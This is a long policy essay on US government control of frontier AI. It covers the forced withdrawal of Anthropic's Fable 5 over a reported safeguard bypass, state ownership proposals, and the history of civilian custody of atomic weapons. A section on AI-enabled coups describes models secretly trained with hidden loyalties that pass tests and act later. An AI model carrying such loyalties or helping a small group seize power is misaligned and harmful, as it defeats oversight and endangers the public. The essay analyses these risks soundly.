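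The government could still have been right to worry. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to trusted partners, so public safety depends on Fable 5's filters, its training to refuse dangerous requests, and Anthropic's monitoring for misuse. The researchers had found a gap in these safeguards within days of the launch, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a "universal" bypass that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. An official might reasonably have feared the next discovery more than this one. But that fear would apply to any model with similar abilities and safeguards, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose such controls on others.

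Whether the forced shutdown was justified depends largely on whether Anthropic really refused to act. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Neither of Anthropic's two accounts mentions such a request. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick when the government had first raised its concerns and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix them. A forced shutdown would be much easier to defend if the government had given Anthropic the evidence and a few days to respond. Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also rejects harmless requests for help with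 ordinary coding more often.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to seek out and deal with security risks, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. When a new model is a substantial advance in areas relevant to national security, the company will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with them. It will quickly tell the government about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse. It also promised teams and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

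Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years, so some of this was not new. Neither account describes a government veto over releases or a penalty if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic is under pressure to comply because officials could send another letter.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would measure how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. Such a scale would have been useful in June, when the two sides disagreed about whether the Amazon finding was trivial or serious. On Anthropic's evidence, that finding would score very low on the first measure.

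### Voluntary review and GPT-5.6

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that appeared to reject compulsory licensing of AI models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models to include. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before they released such a model to other trusted partners, and would help officials choose those partners. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that the draft had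 allowed up to 90 days of access, and that some in the industry had pushed for 14.

The executive order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence or clearance, but a later section preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Lutnick's letter relied on those powers, so it did not contradict the order's text, although a developer who had read the section on model releases would hardly have expected it.

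OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time, and two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from customers and cyber defenders who need them. CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI announced a general launch for 9 July.

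When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given its approval, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said the executive order bars mandatory licensing, but the order only declines to authorise it. Anthropic had just spent 18 days under a licence requirement based on another law.

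OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway, since it had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the launch. But it also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now understood BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. A developer can still decline a review, but it would be taking a considerable risk.

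### Emergency power without published reasons

A government needs some way to stop a dangerous product quickly. If a model could help strangers break into hospitals or power grids, weeks of public consultation would be far too slow, and attackers might learn the method from published evidence. Anthropic accepts this in principle. Two days before the letter, Dario Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. He argued that the government should be able to block any model those testers found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

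Lutnick's order provided neither the outside assessment nor the protection. He published no standard that a model had to meet, so other developers could not tell whether their models would also be restricted. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the order. He said that an "is informed" letter did not require them to. The four members of Congress pointed out that the statute on emerging technologies, which Lutnick had also invoked, does require an interagency process and public notice. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court, so a company in Anthropic's position has fewer legal arguments.

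Without being given reasons, outsiders also could not rule out that a grudge had motivated the order. Hegseth, who had shut Anthropic out of defence work three months earlier, publicly celebrated it. His celebration does not prove that Lutnick shared his motives, and the quick reversal suggests that Commerce wanted the models back on the market. If the government had published a test and applied it to every developer, the suspicion would have been much easier to dismiss.

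Commerce could have acted quickly and still treated Anthropic fairly soon afterward. It could have sent the evidence behind the order with the letter, published its legal reasoning within days, and let the order lapse unless an independent reviewer confirmed it, all while keeping technical details secret. For later cases, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category on its control list to publish the technical thresholds that concern it, which would give all developers the same warning.

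The order also hurt allied governments. Just Security cites Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as saying that many of them were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A week before the letter, a presidential memorandum had directed US agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their missions depended on. The order showed allied governments that they had no such assurance about American models. Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust and notes that the Japanese developer Sakana now advertises a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". If enough foreign customers switch to such models, a future US order will have less effect on the people it is meant to stop.

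## Proposals for government ownership of AI companies

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market without owning a share in Anthropic. A week earlier, on 5 June 2026, President Trump told reporters that his team would look into having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, which he called "a partnership with the American public" (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). Others want the state to own far more, or to run advanced AI development itself.

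| Proposal | Who votes the state's shares | Who appoints directors | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive stake of about 5% | Nobody, or the government in line with the board | Whoever does so now | The company | The company | Talks reported in July, no known deal |
| Sanders bill (50%) | A federal commission | The commission, as far as its shares allow | The company | The company, with the commission's directors on its board | No known progress beyond committee |
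| Soft nationalisation | The state may have none | The company's owners | The company, sometimes with copies on government systems | The company, unless officials object | Under way |
| Single state-run project | Depends on the contracts | Depends on the contracts | The project, under government guard | The president and security officials | No such project |

### A stake without a say

In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives had suggested that the leading US developers each put 5% of their equity into a public fund modeled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, relayed that these were "early conversations", that a deal might need an act of Congress, and that nobody knew whether other companies would join. Rai, in *OpenAI discusses giving US govt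 5% stake as Trump weighs public share*, reported that Altman had discussed the idea with Trump, two cabinet secretaries and Senator Bernie Sanders.

Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports a valuation at which 5% of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion. A fund holding that stake and paying out 5% of its value each year would distribute about $3.1 billion, or roughly $9 per American. The payments would be small even if every other developer took part.

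The reports do not say who would vote the shares. The most likely model is the government's purchase of 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, at $20.47 a share. Intel said the government would have no board seat or information rights and would vote with the board, "with limited exceptions" (OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025)). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the shares as non-voting, but a promise to vote with the board helps management more than non-voting shares would.

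This would have a small effect at OpenAI. Based on shareholdings in October 2025, shareholders other than the Foundation would need about 90% of their combined votes to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. If OpenAI issued the government a 5% stake on Intel's terms, the remaining shareholders would need about 95%, and the Foundation would still appoint every director.

The government's stake in Intel is also hard to call passive because it comes with a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share. The government can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its business of making chips for other companies, according to Wccftech's *Trump Intel Said Yes to 10 Percent Stake*. If Intel sold control of that business, which the government wants it to keep, its other shareholders' stakes could therefore be diluted. A similar warrant could discourage an AI developer from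 moving its data centres abroad.

A government can also influence a company without owning shares in it. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him over alleged misconduct. The board reportedly acted under intense lobbying from the White House, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. The government owned no shares in Nvidia, although Trump then said it was "probably not too late" to buy some.

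No agreement on OpenAI's 5% is known, and the same report still described it only as something Altman had discussed in July. The Trump administration has announced 43 other deals for shares or warrants, mainly in chips, minerals and quantum computing, often with structures whose legal authority analysts consider untested (Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*). Canada has gone further in AI, announcing an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in the developer Cohere. Its AI minister said this would give Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology" (BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake*), which suggests the government does not plan to be a passive investor.

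### Half the shares, by law

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares, leaving the Treasury with half of each company's shares. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would halve every existing owner's fraction. If the company later issued more shares, including to employees, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury.

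A seven-member commission would vote these shares and elect as many directors as the shares allow. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The minority party would only be consulted, and on just five of the seats, though Sanders's office calls the names bipartisan.

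The commission's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even at the shareholders' expense. The bill expressly overrides the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that the bill would also override company bylaws and the board or shareholder votes normally required to issue new shares.

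At some developers, those rules protect the mission, so a bill aimed at "oligarchs" would also weaken the bodies meant to restrain them. The bill takes half of every class of stock, so the OpenAI Foundation would have to share its Class N stock, and its power to appoint directors, equally with the commission. Read literally, the bill would also make Anthropic issue the government a second Class T share, matching the Long-Term Benefit Trust's, and a second Class F share, matching the founders'. Neither the trust nor the founders could then elect directors alone, and the bill has no procedure for breaking a tie.

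The bill also gives companies 90 days to separate their AI business from their other operations. Google would have to spin off Google DeepMind, and the federal government would own half of it. AI companies could not share directors with other kinds of organisation, which would apparently force the nine people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards to leave one of them.

The bill does not address model weights or releases. The company would keep its weights, and a commission that wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the board. The commission would be well placed to do so because it would hold half the votes and need little support from others.

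Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic works, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but the source of the cash is unclear. Under the bill, the fund need not sell shares to make the payments, and the leading developers spend their money on computers rather than dividends. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a precedent for collecting a tax in kind, a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect one in oyster shells. But a court might view a tax that takes half of a company differently, because shares can carry voting rights.

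In the summer the bill had one sponsor and was still in the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). No vote on it is known, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, so a new version would have better prospects, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. When a reporter raised the overlap with Sanders, Trump said that the economic views of his own voters and Sanders's "aren't that far apart".

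### Control without shares, and a single project

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash 2026) argues that nationalisation has already begun, through subsidies, purchasing, export controls and the allocation of computing power as well as shareholdings. The government's treatment of Anthropic supports this argument. For 18 days in June, Lutnick decided who could use the company's two best models, although the government had no votes or directors there and did not need the weights. Unlike a 5% stake, a telephone call from the White House may not appear in public records, so this kind of control is harder to track.

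A state could also build its own AI developer and leave private ones alone. Kim bases this proposal on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company Congress created after rejecting Henry Ford's bid to buy government factories and lease a dam. A public AI developer would control its own model weights and releases. It would need tens of billions of dollars and researchers willing to accept government pay.

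In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could be trusted to handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected developers and cloud providers to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, much as defence contractors work for the Pentagon, rather than be seized by the government. The core researchers would move to a secure site. He compared the effort to the atomic bomb project.

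Private investors might still own the companies in such a project, vote their shares and elect directors, but this would give them little control. The government would guard the weights, and decisions about their use would go up the chain of command to the president. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory (Futurism). By early December 2026 the government had not merged the developers or announced a plan to do so, though Aschenbrenner's dates had not yet passed.

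### The case for state ownership

Aschenbrenner's main argument is that private companies probably cannot protect their weights from theft by a determined foreign state, whereas a government can vet staff and guard buildings as it does for nuclear weapons. He may be right about the threat, but protection does not require ownership. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for a Top Secret clearance while Anthropic was a private company. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, found it unclear whether a single project would be more secure overall, because there would be fewer places to guard but a thief would need to break into only one.

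A single owner could also end the race between companies, each of which fears losing customers if it stops to test a model. The owner would have to control all the companies, because a passive stake would not stop them from racing. A US project would still be competing with China, which might speed up in response.

The Sanders bill gives the public only weak power to slow AI development, although Sanders says the public "must have the ability to slow it down". The bill forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies to coordinate their competitive conduct. The commission might violate that prohibition if it made OpenAI and Anthropic delay their models at the same time. It could press each company separately, but the first to slow down would lose business to the other.

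Supporters also want the people who make decisions about AI to be accountable to voters. Ackerman attacks Anthropic for proposing that regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Any such rule needs a number, but it is fair to ask why a company should suggest it. Sanders's commission would publish its votes every quarter, and voters could punish the politicians who chose its members. A secret project would be much less accountable. The public might learn more about a listed company than about a government laboratory whose budget and tests were classified.

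Of these aims, giving the public a share of the gains is the easiest to achieve without ownership. Anthropic has been exploring a "digital dividend" that would pay Americans from taxes on the AI sector. Unlike a tax on profits, shares gain value while a company is growing but not making a profit. But a tax raises money without giving the government votes, so the main argument for ownership has to be control.

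### Owner, customer and regulator

In the R Street Institute's paper against nationalisation, Adam Thierer describes markets as a "discovery process" in which companies try different ideas and customers find out which work. Under state ownership, he argues, officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His objection is strong against a single project, which would rely entirely on one approach, but much weaker against a non-voting 5% stake in every leading developer, because officials would not have to choose between companies or approaches.

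Even a passive owner has a conflict of interest if it also regulates the company. If the government held 5% of OpenAI, an antitrust ruling that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public fund about $6 billion. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says that a referee with a stake in the teams "introduces a whole host of problems" (CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Trump himself owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

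Kalash supports limited public stakes but would not let any ministry that regulates or buys AI hold them. A separate fund would hold them with capped or suspended voting rights, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a purely financial mandate. He would also rule out bailouts, preferential contracts and immunity from antitrust law. These conditions are sensible, but whoever can replace the fund's managers could still influence their decisions.

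Companies could also end up giving the government a stake in exchange for being left alone. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes the OpenAI proposal as Trump "demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". The timing fits, since the Financial Times report came a week after OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund in April. It may have been sincere then and still have found the idea more attractive once it needed political support in Washington.

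Foreign customers might trust American AI less if the US government owned part of the companies that make it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, predicted that "nobody" would trust such a company, and compared this to American distrust of the Chinese company Huawei. His prediction is probably too strong for a small stake, because the June order, which required no government ownership, gave foreigners good reason to worry. They would have much stronger grounds for distrust if security officials ran the project that produced American AI.

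A single project would also remove the checks that rival developers provide. When the government called Fable 5's flaw dangerous, Anthropic could test eight other models and argue that they had the same flaw. Researchers who distrust their employer can join a competitor, but they would have few places to go if the projects merged. Rivalry does not always encourage restraint, however. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms, its competitors accepted them.

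### How a few people could seize power with AI

Political misuse is the most serious objection, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the fullest account of it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought paper. They start from the premise that even dictators need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of these people refuse, a seizure of power fails. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

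A president who wanted to cancel an election today would need generals to deploy troops, soldiers to obey, police to arrest opponents and officials to stop the count. Many would hesitate, and any of them could warn a journalist or a judge. If AI systems that obeyed the president did most of this work, he would no longer need these people's consent.

Whether AI systems would obey depends on how their developer trained them and who instructs them. A head of state could openly demand systems that follow his orders even if those orders are illegal. A few people inside a developer could instead secretly train a model to serve them. That model might pass its tests, be deployed by the military and act on its hidden loyalty later. If it also helped to train its successors, it could give them the same loyalty.

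The third danger in the paper is exclusive access to the best AI. A small group with such access would have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while its opponents in the legislature, the courts and the rest of the army would have nothing comparable. The group could use this advantage to gather power gradually, well before anyone used robots to seize power by force.

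All of this depends on AI that can do the work of officials and soldiers, and in 2026 people still did most of that work. Governments would also have to buy and deploy the replacements, which takes years and public money. That gives the public time to notice, but each purchase might look like ordinary modernisation. A plotter also wouldn't need to replace everyone, because a small loyal force can be enough if it moves quickly and the rest of the army does not intervene.

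Under one set of proposals, developers would write rules against helping with coups, train their models to follow these rules, and include the rules in government contracts. Independent experts would test models for secret loyalties, and security would be strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with the models. Developers would also share their most powerful systems with several independent bodies, so that no single group has them to itself. Governments would limit their own use of AI by law, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

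The rule about refusals conflicts with how the Pentagon has treated Anthropic. To build a model that will not help with a coup, a developer has to train it to refuse some of its customer's orders. The D.C. Circuit accepted that such training could make a supplier a security risk, so a developer that added the safeguard on its own might lose its military business. Congress could solve this by requiring every military AI system to refuse plainly unlawful orders.

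The argument depends very little on who owns the company, because a chief executive could give an AI a secret loyalty to them as easily as a president could openly demand its loyalty. Aschenbrenner has a similar fear but concludes that superintelligence would be more dangerous under a private company's chief executive than under a government with courts, a constitution and an established chain of command. Those protections, however, work because judges can rely on officials to carry out their rulings and soldiers can refuse illegal orders. They would be weakest once AI had taken over those jobs, unless the AI put the law above its superiors' orders.

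Governments start with an advantage in staging a coup because they already command soldiers and police and can keep their plans secret. A company would first have to get its systems into the armed forces or find a way to defeat them. The coup argument is therefore strongest against a single state-run project, which would combine the best AI with existing military power and leave no rival developer able to help the opposition. A private monopoly that supplied the whole army would be nearly as dangerous. A government that held 5% of each of several competing developers would be hardly any closer to a coup than it is now.

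The Sanders bill falls somewhere in between. Separate companies would keep their model weights, but one commission would have directors at all of them, so a president who gained control of it could pressure the whole industry at once. The rule against removing commissioners without cause might not prevent this, because the Supreme Court has weakened such protections since 2020. Soft nationalisation could also be risky if it gave officials long, exclusive use of the best models. The voluntary review that Trump set up in June allows up to 30 days' early access, which is probably too short to create this risk while several developers have similar models.

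Forethought's paper on a single Western AI project tentatively concluded that creating one would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. If a government went ahead anyway, it could divide the work between teams that each held their own model weights and answered to different officials. Congress and the courts would also need access to models as capable as the president's, and staff who knew how to use them.

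## The atomic bomb project and the fight over civilian control

Aschenbrenner compared a national AI project to the one that built the atomic bomb. A few physicists started the bomb project in 1939, and within three years the US Army controlled it. After the war, Congress gave the work and the bombs to a civilian commission. The armed forces then spent twenty years regaining custody of the bombs, although the law's rules on custody hardly changed.

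### From the physicists to the Army

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. Roosevelt appointed a small advisory committee, and control of the work changed three times over the next three years.

| Period | Who ran the work | Money | Secrecy | Aim |
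| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1939–40 | Advisory Committee on Uranium | A first grant of $6,000 | Physicists agreed among themselves to hold back papers | Test whether a chain reaction was possible |
| 1940–41 | National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) | About $300,000 in contracts | Military rules on documents and staff | Find out whether a bomb was feasible |
| 1941–42 | Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) | Plans for tens of millions | Much the same | Build a bomb in time for the war |
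| 1942–46 | US Army | About $2 billion | Secret sites and strict separation between laboratories | Produce a usable bomb as fast as possible |

Vannevar Bush, an engineer and science administrator, persuaded Roosevelt to create the NDRC in June 1940. The committee expected to work mainly for the Army and Navy, so it adopted their security rules, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. It vetted employees, classified sensitive papers and kept each group's work separate. The physicists were therefore working under military secrecy rules two years before the Army took charge of them.

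By late 1941 officials thought a bomb was likely enough to justify an "all out" effort. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account of the project, they also considered the NDRC's uranium section badly organised for the job. In November the NDRC agreed to give up the work, which went to the OSRD, a newer agency that Bush also ran. The Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development* describes the OSRD as an answer to the NDRC's deficiencies.

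Making a bomb also required enormous factories. Army engineers joined the scientists' meetings in March 1942 because they knew how to build on that scale and keep it secret, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan District Formed* recounts that Bush himself advised Roosevelt to give the Army full responsibility. At first nobody had the job of settling disputes between the officers and the scientists' committee, and the Nuclear Museum says this made scarce materials harder to get. In September the Army put Leslie Groves in charge. He expected scientists to move from the laboratory to production in record time, even if that meant being less cautious than usual.

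Bush willingly handed the project to the Army because it could build the plants, much as DeepMind's founders later sold their company for money and computers. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but they had no say in what would happen if that threat disappeared. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its effort. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

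### What the scientists could still influence

Under the Army, scientists still made most technical decisions. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, and he and three other physicists advised the Interim Committee, a group of officials considering how to use the bomb. One of the four, Arthur Compton, wanted more scientists to take part, and on 2 June 1945 he told the staff of his Chicago laboratory what the committee had found. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the "flurry of activity" that followed.

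The best-known result was a report by seven of the laboratory's scientists, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, wanted the government to treat the bomb as a question of long-term policy. They predicted that the United States could keep the bomb secret for a few years at most, because scientists elsewhere already knew the underlying facts, and that an arms race would follow unless countries agreed on international control. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, explains that the scientists opposed using the bomb on a city and wanted a demonstration first.

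The Franck report came too late to affect the Interim Committee's recommendation of 1 June to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee's four scientific advisers considered a demonstration but said they could not think of one likely to end the war. The Franck group was right that the secret would not last, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. But its members could only advise, and their preamble said they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy.

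Truman, who became president in April 1945, had formal control of the project but used little of it. Groves later called Truman's decision "one of noninterference", according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* (The President and the Bomb). Truman did not approve the strike order in writing. The secretary of war approved the plan, and a secret 1943 agreement also required Britain's consent. Truman resembled the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model, which approves whatever management proposes. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, however, he ordered that no more bombs be dropped without his approval.

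### Two bills for peacetime

In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped draft. The bill would have let serving officers sit on a part-time governing board and hold the full-time posts of administrator and deputy administrator. Bush and Groves both testified in favor of it.

Many of the project's scientists opposed the bill because they had worked under Army secrecy and did not want it to continue in peacetime. Other critics argued that officers trained to obey orders would not respond well enough to public opinion. The officers could reply that the Army had built the bomb in three years, which was strong evidence of their competence but had little bearing on who should decide what to do with atomic energy after the war.

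Senator Brien McMahon offered a rival bill that gave the work to a civilian commission, and Truman came to support it. Senator Arthur Vandenberg added a Military Liaison Committee to keep the armed forces informed of what the commission was doing. By then the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had strengthened the case for secrecy. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the scientists' original bill had emphasised openness, but late changes added heavy punishments for passing on nuclear secrets. The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

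### What the 1946 Act established

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. They could hold no other job, and the president could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A military officer had to run the division that worked on weapons. The armed forces could appeal the commission's actions to the president, whose decision was final.

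The AEC owned all fissile material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), even if a private laboratory had made it. It also owned every plant that could produce enough for a bomb, although private contractors could operate these plants. The Act revoked patents useful only for nuclear weapons or for making fissile material. It entitled owners of material or patents to "just compensation".

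The Act went further still with information, defining all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power as "restricted data" unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Although the same section directed the commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms", information in these fields was secret from the moment someone discovered it, without an official having to classify it. Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

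These rules cut off Britain, which had contributed scientists and research to the wartime project. The commission could not exchange information with other countries, even about industrial uses, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958. Britain's claim to continued cooperation had rested on secret agreements between leaders, which most members of Congress had never seen, and DeepMind's secret agreement with Google had a similar weakness.

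### Truman's refusal in 1948

The AEC received the Army's bombs at the end of 1946. The following April its chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman that there were only about 13. None was assembled, and no trained team was available to assemble them.

The armed forces soon asked for custody of the weapons, by which they meant accounting for, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and research. At a meeting in New Mexico in May 1948, Norris Bradbury, the head of Los Alamos, argued that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. General Kenneth Nichols, formerly Groves's assistant, replied that troops could rely on a weapon in battle only if they had handled and repaired it themselves. He also wanted a single chain of command, because two organisations sharing responsibility might fail to act in an emergency.

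Truman heard both sides on 21 July, weeks after the Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin. Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs the meeting, mainly from Lilienthal's diary. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, requested custody of the whole stockpile, with the unanimous support of the service chiefs. He argued that divided custody could cause a fatal delay after a surprise attack. Lilienthal repeated the technical objections, but argued mainly on principle that civilians should hold the bomb because it was unlike other weapons.

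The secretary of the Air Force then compared the bomb to a product that improves once salesmen hear customers' complaints. Truman replied that it "isn't a military weapon" and that it was used to "wipe out women and children". The Army secretary argued that spending 98% of the atomic budget on weapons made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

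Lilienthal's diary favours his own side, but Truman's formal reply is consistent with it. Truman cited public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the world situation. In September he tacitly approved a separate policy that only the president could decide to use atomic weapons. That policy did not cover who held the bombs, though in practice the armed forces could not use bombs they did not have.

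### How the armed forces got the bombs

| Date | What the armed forces received | What the AEC kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | Non-nuclear parts, at bases in Britain and Guam and on aircraft carriers | The nuclear parts |
| 1951 | A small number of nuclear parts, sent to Guam | The rest |
| 1953 | Authority for more nuclear parts, to match the parts overseas | Most of the stockpile |
| 1955 | Custody of smaller weapons at bases and on ships | Legal custody of those above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the Hiroshima bomb |
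| 1959 | All weapons at bases and on ships, roughly four-fifths of the stockpile | A reserve |
| 1967 | All remaining finished weapons | None |

Truman began the transfers after the Korean War broke out in June 1950. The armed forces wanted bombs near their aircraft, and he at first sent only the non-nuclear parts, which let the AEC keep the nuclear material. In April 1951 he released nuclear parts as well. Gordon Dean, by then the AEC's chairman, telephoned the White House when he learned of the request, but Truman had already decided. The decision was lawful, but Dean had no chance to argue against it.

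Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, five days later. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, a book review, reports that Wellerstein sees an unspoken bargain in which Truman gave the armed forces some bombs to show his support while removing a popular general. An unspoken bargain is difficult to prove, and the war also gave Truman a military reason for the transfer.

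Eisenhower moved much faster, but in 1955 he left the largest weapons in AEC custody even when they were at military bases. The commission therefore had to send civilian custodians to air bases and ships, which proved impractical at sea. From 1956 the AEC designated the commanding officers of those bases and ships as its custodians, so the same officer could hold a bomb for the AEC and be responsible for using it in war.

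By May 1961 the AEC held less than a tenth of the stockpile, according to a paper attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which was written for President Kennedy's national security adviser. Belk thought the commission still wanted to keep custody. Its new chairman, Seaborg, had signed the Franck Report. In July 1966 Seaborg proposed giving the remaining weapons to the Defense Department, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson approved the transfer in February 1967.

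The main official account of these transfers is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). It concludes that a bitter dispute ended in "amicable harmony", which is how the winning side saw it. The paper attached to Belk's memorandum summarises the AEC's own account and has a section headed "Breakdown of AEC Custody".

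### Why the law did not stop it

The Act let the president order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it. The Act set no limit on the number of weapons and did not require him to consult the commission or notify the public. Congress left this section largely unchanged when it rewrote the Act in 1954. Each president could therefore decide whether to keep the weapons in civilian custody.

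The AEC also depended on the armed forces to guard, inspect and maintain the bombs. At one storage site in 1950, it had 11 employees alongside about 500 military personnel. The AEC had formal custody of the weapons, but the armed forces already had much of the effective control. The work also trained the soldiers, so two years after Bradbury said they could not maintain the weapons, his claim was no longer credible.

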